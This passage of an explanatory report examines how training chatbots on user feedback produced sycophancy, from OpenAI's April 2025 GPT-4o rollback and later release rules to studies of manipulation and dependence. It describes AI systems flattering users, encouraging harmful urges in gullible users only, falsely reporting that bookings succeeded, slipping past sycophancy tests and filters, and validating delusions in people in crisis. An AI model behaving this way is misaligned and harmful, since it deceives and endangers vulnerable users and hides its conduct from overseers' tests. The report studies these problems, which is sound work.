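GG is much weaker evidence against blaming user feedback in general, because OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses. OpenAI's first explanation also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of training its models, without saying when it had begun using them. Most plausibly, training on user preferences had been making GPT-4o more agreeable for some time, and the April changes pushed it further. In Meta's experiment, giving heart reactions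 more weight made the chatbot's tone warmer, which supports the direction of this effect. But nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much LUPO, the thumbs-up reward and the other changes each contributed.

The role of user approval in the release is much better established. OpenAI says it released HH because positive signals from users outweighed its testers' doubts, and that explanation holds regardless of what made HH sycophantic.

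### New release rules and GPT-5

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Imperfect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough to block one, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH. The company also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

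OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI employee who admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on future models.

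In its first explanation, OpenAI had also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. A person who follows flattering advice may regret it a month later, and a survey then could detect that regret. A count of return visits might not, since HH had done better than its rivals on daily returns.

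GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable. In targeted tests by OpenAI, the share of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the complaints that followed are consistent with them. Many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. One told Altman that people's strong bonds with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". He restored the older model for paying subscribers.

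That reaction shows that a company can't count on users to welcome a less sycophantic chatbot. Some of those who complained may have missed warmth more than flattery, and a chatbot can be warm while telling someone that their plan is weak. Thumbs-up clicks and return visits don't show which of the two a person valued. In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

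### Pressure to raise usage

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange." He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI could meet its target for daily users without making conversations longer or more absorbing, by attracting new people or making the product faster. Fidji Simo, who led its product work, was urging staff to improve speed and reliability and to help people discover existing features. But an update that made existing users return more often, as HH had, would also help meet the target.

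OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company looks at return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people abandon software that fails them. In Chai Research's tests, the signal that raised retention most was whether users accepted a response without asking for another. But HH complicates Wong's argument, because it brought people back more often than the other candidates in the A/B test, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days over its behavior.

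On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Newser's *Altman* (2025) reports that he postponed work on advertising, health, shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT as Google caught up. He called for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of the intended result. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the higher engagement. He also wanted more personalization, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and can lead it to mirror a person's tone.

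The memo shows that OpenAI's leadership still saw user feedback as a way to compete seven months after the rollback. It does not show that later models were more sycophantic. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. By then the company had tests for sycophancy, which it had lacked in April, and a stated policy that they could stop a release. How well those safeguards work depends on whether executives will hold back a version that users like when a competitor is gaining on them, which they failed to do with HH.

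### The Model Spec in late 2026

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version organizes the rules around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

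The new text also addresses the difference between what people want in the moment and what they would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But the Spec warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, because this would replace the person's judgment with its own. The model should help people reflect and then leave the decision to them. A thumbs-up given seconds after a response is a poor measure of whether the model has done this, since the user may not have had time to reconsider.

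OpenAI trained and released the April update even though its Model Spec already stated that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. It did so because its training rewards favored other behavior and no release test checked for flattery. OpenAI says that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec either, and that it is testing new training methods to teach them its values.

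## Whether feedback training leads to manipulation and dependence

The April 2025 update flattered people so openly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A chatbot that treated almost everyone well and a few people badly would be much harder to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a chatbot by training it on ratings from simulated users. Other researchers have since measured how agreeable chatbots affect real people, but mostly by instructing a chatbot to agree rather than training it on feedback.

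### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the former and away from the latter, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

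| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Having tried it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | Leave out the risks |
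| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the team trained Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people who confide in a chatbot about an addiction presumably don't reward it for encouraging the addiction. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps. The notes described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

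This happens because training adjusts how a chatbot responds to a particular text, including whatever that text reveals about the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent users rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while gullible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gullible, the average ratings are:

| The chatbot's behavior | Average rating |
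|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 8.02 |

A chatbot that could not tell gullible users from independent ones would gain from encouragement only if more than about 55% of users were gullible. A chatbot that can tell them apart gains from encouragement at any percentage, because independent users' ratings come from other conversations and so do little to discourage it.

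The sign that a user will reward harmful answers can be arbitrary. In one variant, half the users rewarded such answers, and the notes about users differed only in their favorite color. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red but not those who liked blue. In another variant, every user opened with the same message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It responded harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful answers and in 20% of conversations with the others.

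Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its response, so training can exploit only the weaknesses raters have on average.

### Why tests and safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harmful answers. The therapy model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

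Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests would have been wrongly reassured.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but less than they expected. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy setting, some borderline conversations got past the filter, and the chatbot still learned from them to give harmful encouragement.

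When the team had a model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating or deceiving users for the users' own benefit. A developer who read this reasoning might therefore have noticed a problem that the test scores did not show.

### How far the simulation carries over

Williams and colleagues built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky actions led to better ratings. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

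Real feedback is also much sparser. If users like the gullible ones sent 2% of all messages to Meta's assistant and left hearts at the usual rate of about one per thousand messages, their hearts would appear on only one message in 50,000, though that is still 20,000 hearts in a billion messages. The chance of training picking up a pattern from those hearts would depend on how consistently these users rewarded harmful answers and on the other rewards used.

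Some theorists expect manipulation to be worst when training rewards long-term results, as it did for the simulated recommenders that shifted users' tastes. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with training on one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training, so their experiment did little to test the prediction.

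Some evidence comes from real people. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Those raters knew less about the answers than they thought, but the model had no personal details about them to draw on. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. This supports the idea that a minority can have a large influence on training, though these users were deliberately trying to corrupt the model.

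### Whether people return to a chatbot that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who received endorsement felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses as better and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

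In another of the experiments, in which 804 people responded to imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In Meta's experiment, training on heart reactions made a chatbot warmer. If that training didn't also make the chatbot endorse more of what users did, it may not have distorted their judgment in this way.

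The 13% figure comes from comparing endorsement with disapproval, so some participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery. It also measures what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they kept using the chatbot or became dependent on it.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

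Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart (2026) in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behavior. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. This suggests that people already get a good deal of validation from ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't suggest that training on user feedback is the reason.

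Sycophancy can also lower people's trust in an assistant, as María Victoria Carro found in a randomized study, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024). Participants in that study could check the assistant's answers, so they had a chance to notice when it agreed with a mistake. Users have a much harder time checking who was right in a quarrel, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". User feedback may therefore discourage sycophancy about checkable facts while rewarding it in personal advice. The Chatbot Arena votes on moral and interpersonal claims fit this pattern.

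### Whether repeated use leads to dependence

A single conversation can't show whether someone comes to rely on a chatbot, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned most participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, and gave the rest no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and a second step removed any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's responses.

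By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The study's analysis suggests that this was because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

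The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ in time spent with other people, emotional well-being, or how highly they rated themselves against the average person. However, PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports higher self-ratings in experiments where people discussed political topics with a sycophantic chatbot.

These effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. But the study lasted only three weeks, and its chatbots, unlike many current products, did not remember earlier conversations. The study provides good evidence that agreement can make a chatbot compete with friends as a source of advice. It could not test whether people would find it hard to stop, because the researchers paid participants to complete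 a fixed number of conversations.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied heavier reliance by recruiting 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used it more.

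Ibrahim and colleagues cite two surveys, by Perlis and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, but caution that the direction of the link is unclear.

### Crisis cases and prevalence estimates

The most serious reports concern people who lost touch with reality or became suicidal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations in which ChatGPT at times suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family.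 His parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

The exchanges are strong evidence that a deployed chatbot validated delusions and responded dangerously to people in distress, but weaker evidence that training on user feedback caused this behavior. OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails from users in March 2025, before the April update added the thumbs-up reward, although the company had trained earlier versions on users' choices between responses.

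The number of cases also doesn't measure how many crises ChatGPT caused. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Some of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot. But reporters can find only the cases someone tells them about, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

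OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT." But the estimates have no comparison group, such as similar people who use another chatbot or none. OpenAI also took the sample after replacing GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, so the estimates can't show whether attachment fell after the change. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor but still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

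### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the well-being of people who use a chatbot trained on user feedback with that of people who use an otherwise identical chatbot trained without it. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, with what they call the first long-term experimental evidence on how sycophantic AI affects users, but they made their chatbot agreeable through instructions. Training on thumbs-up clicks might produce milder agreement, or agreement that varies between users as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

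Companies already have most of what such a study would need. For several months, Meta could have given some consenting users the assistant it trained on hearts and others the baseline version, then asked both groups about their mood, their relationships and whether they had tried to use the assistant less. A company would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction. For an effect a quarter of that size, it would need about 6,300 per version, a tiny share of any major chatbot's users.
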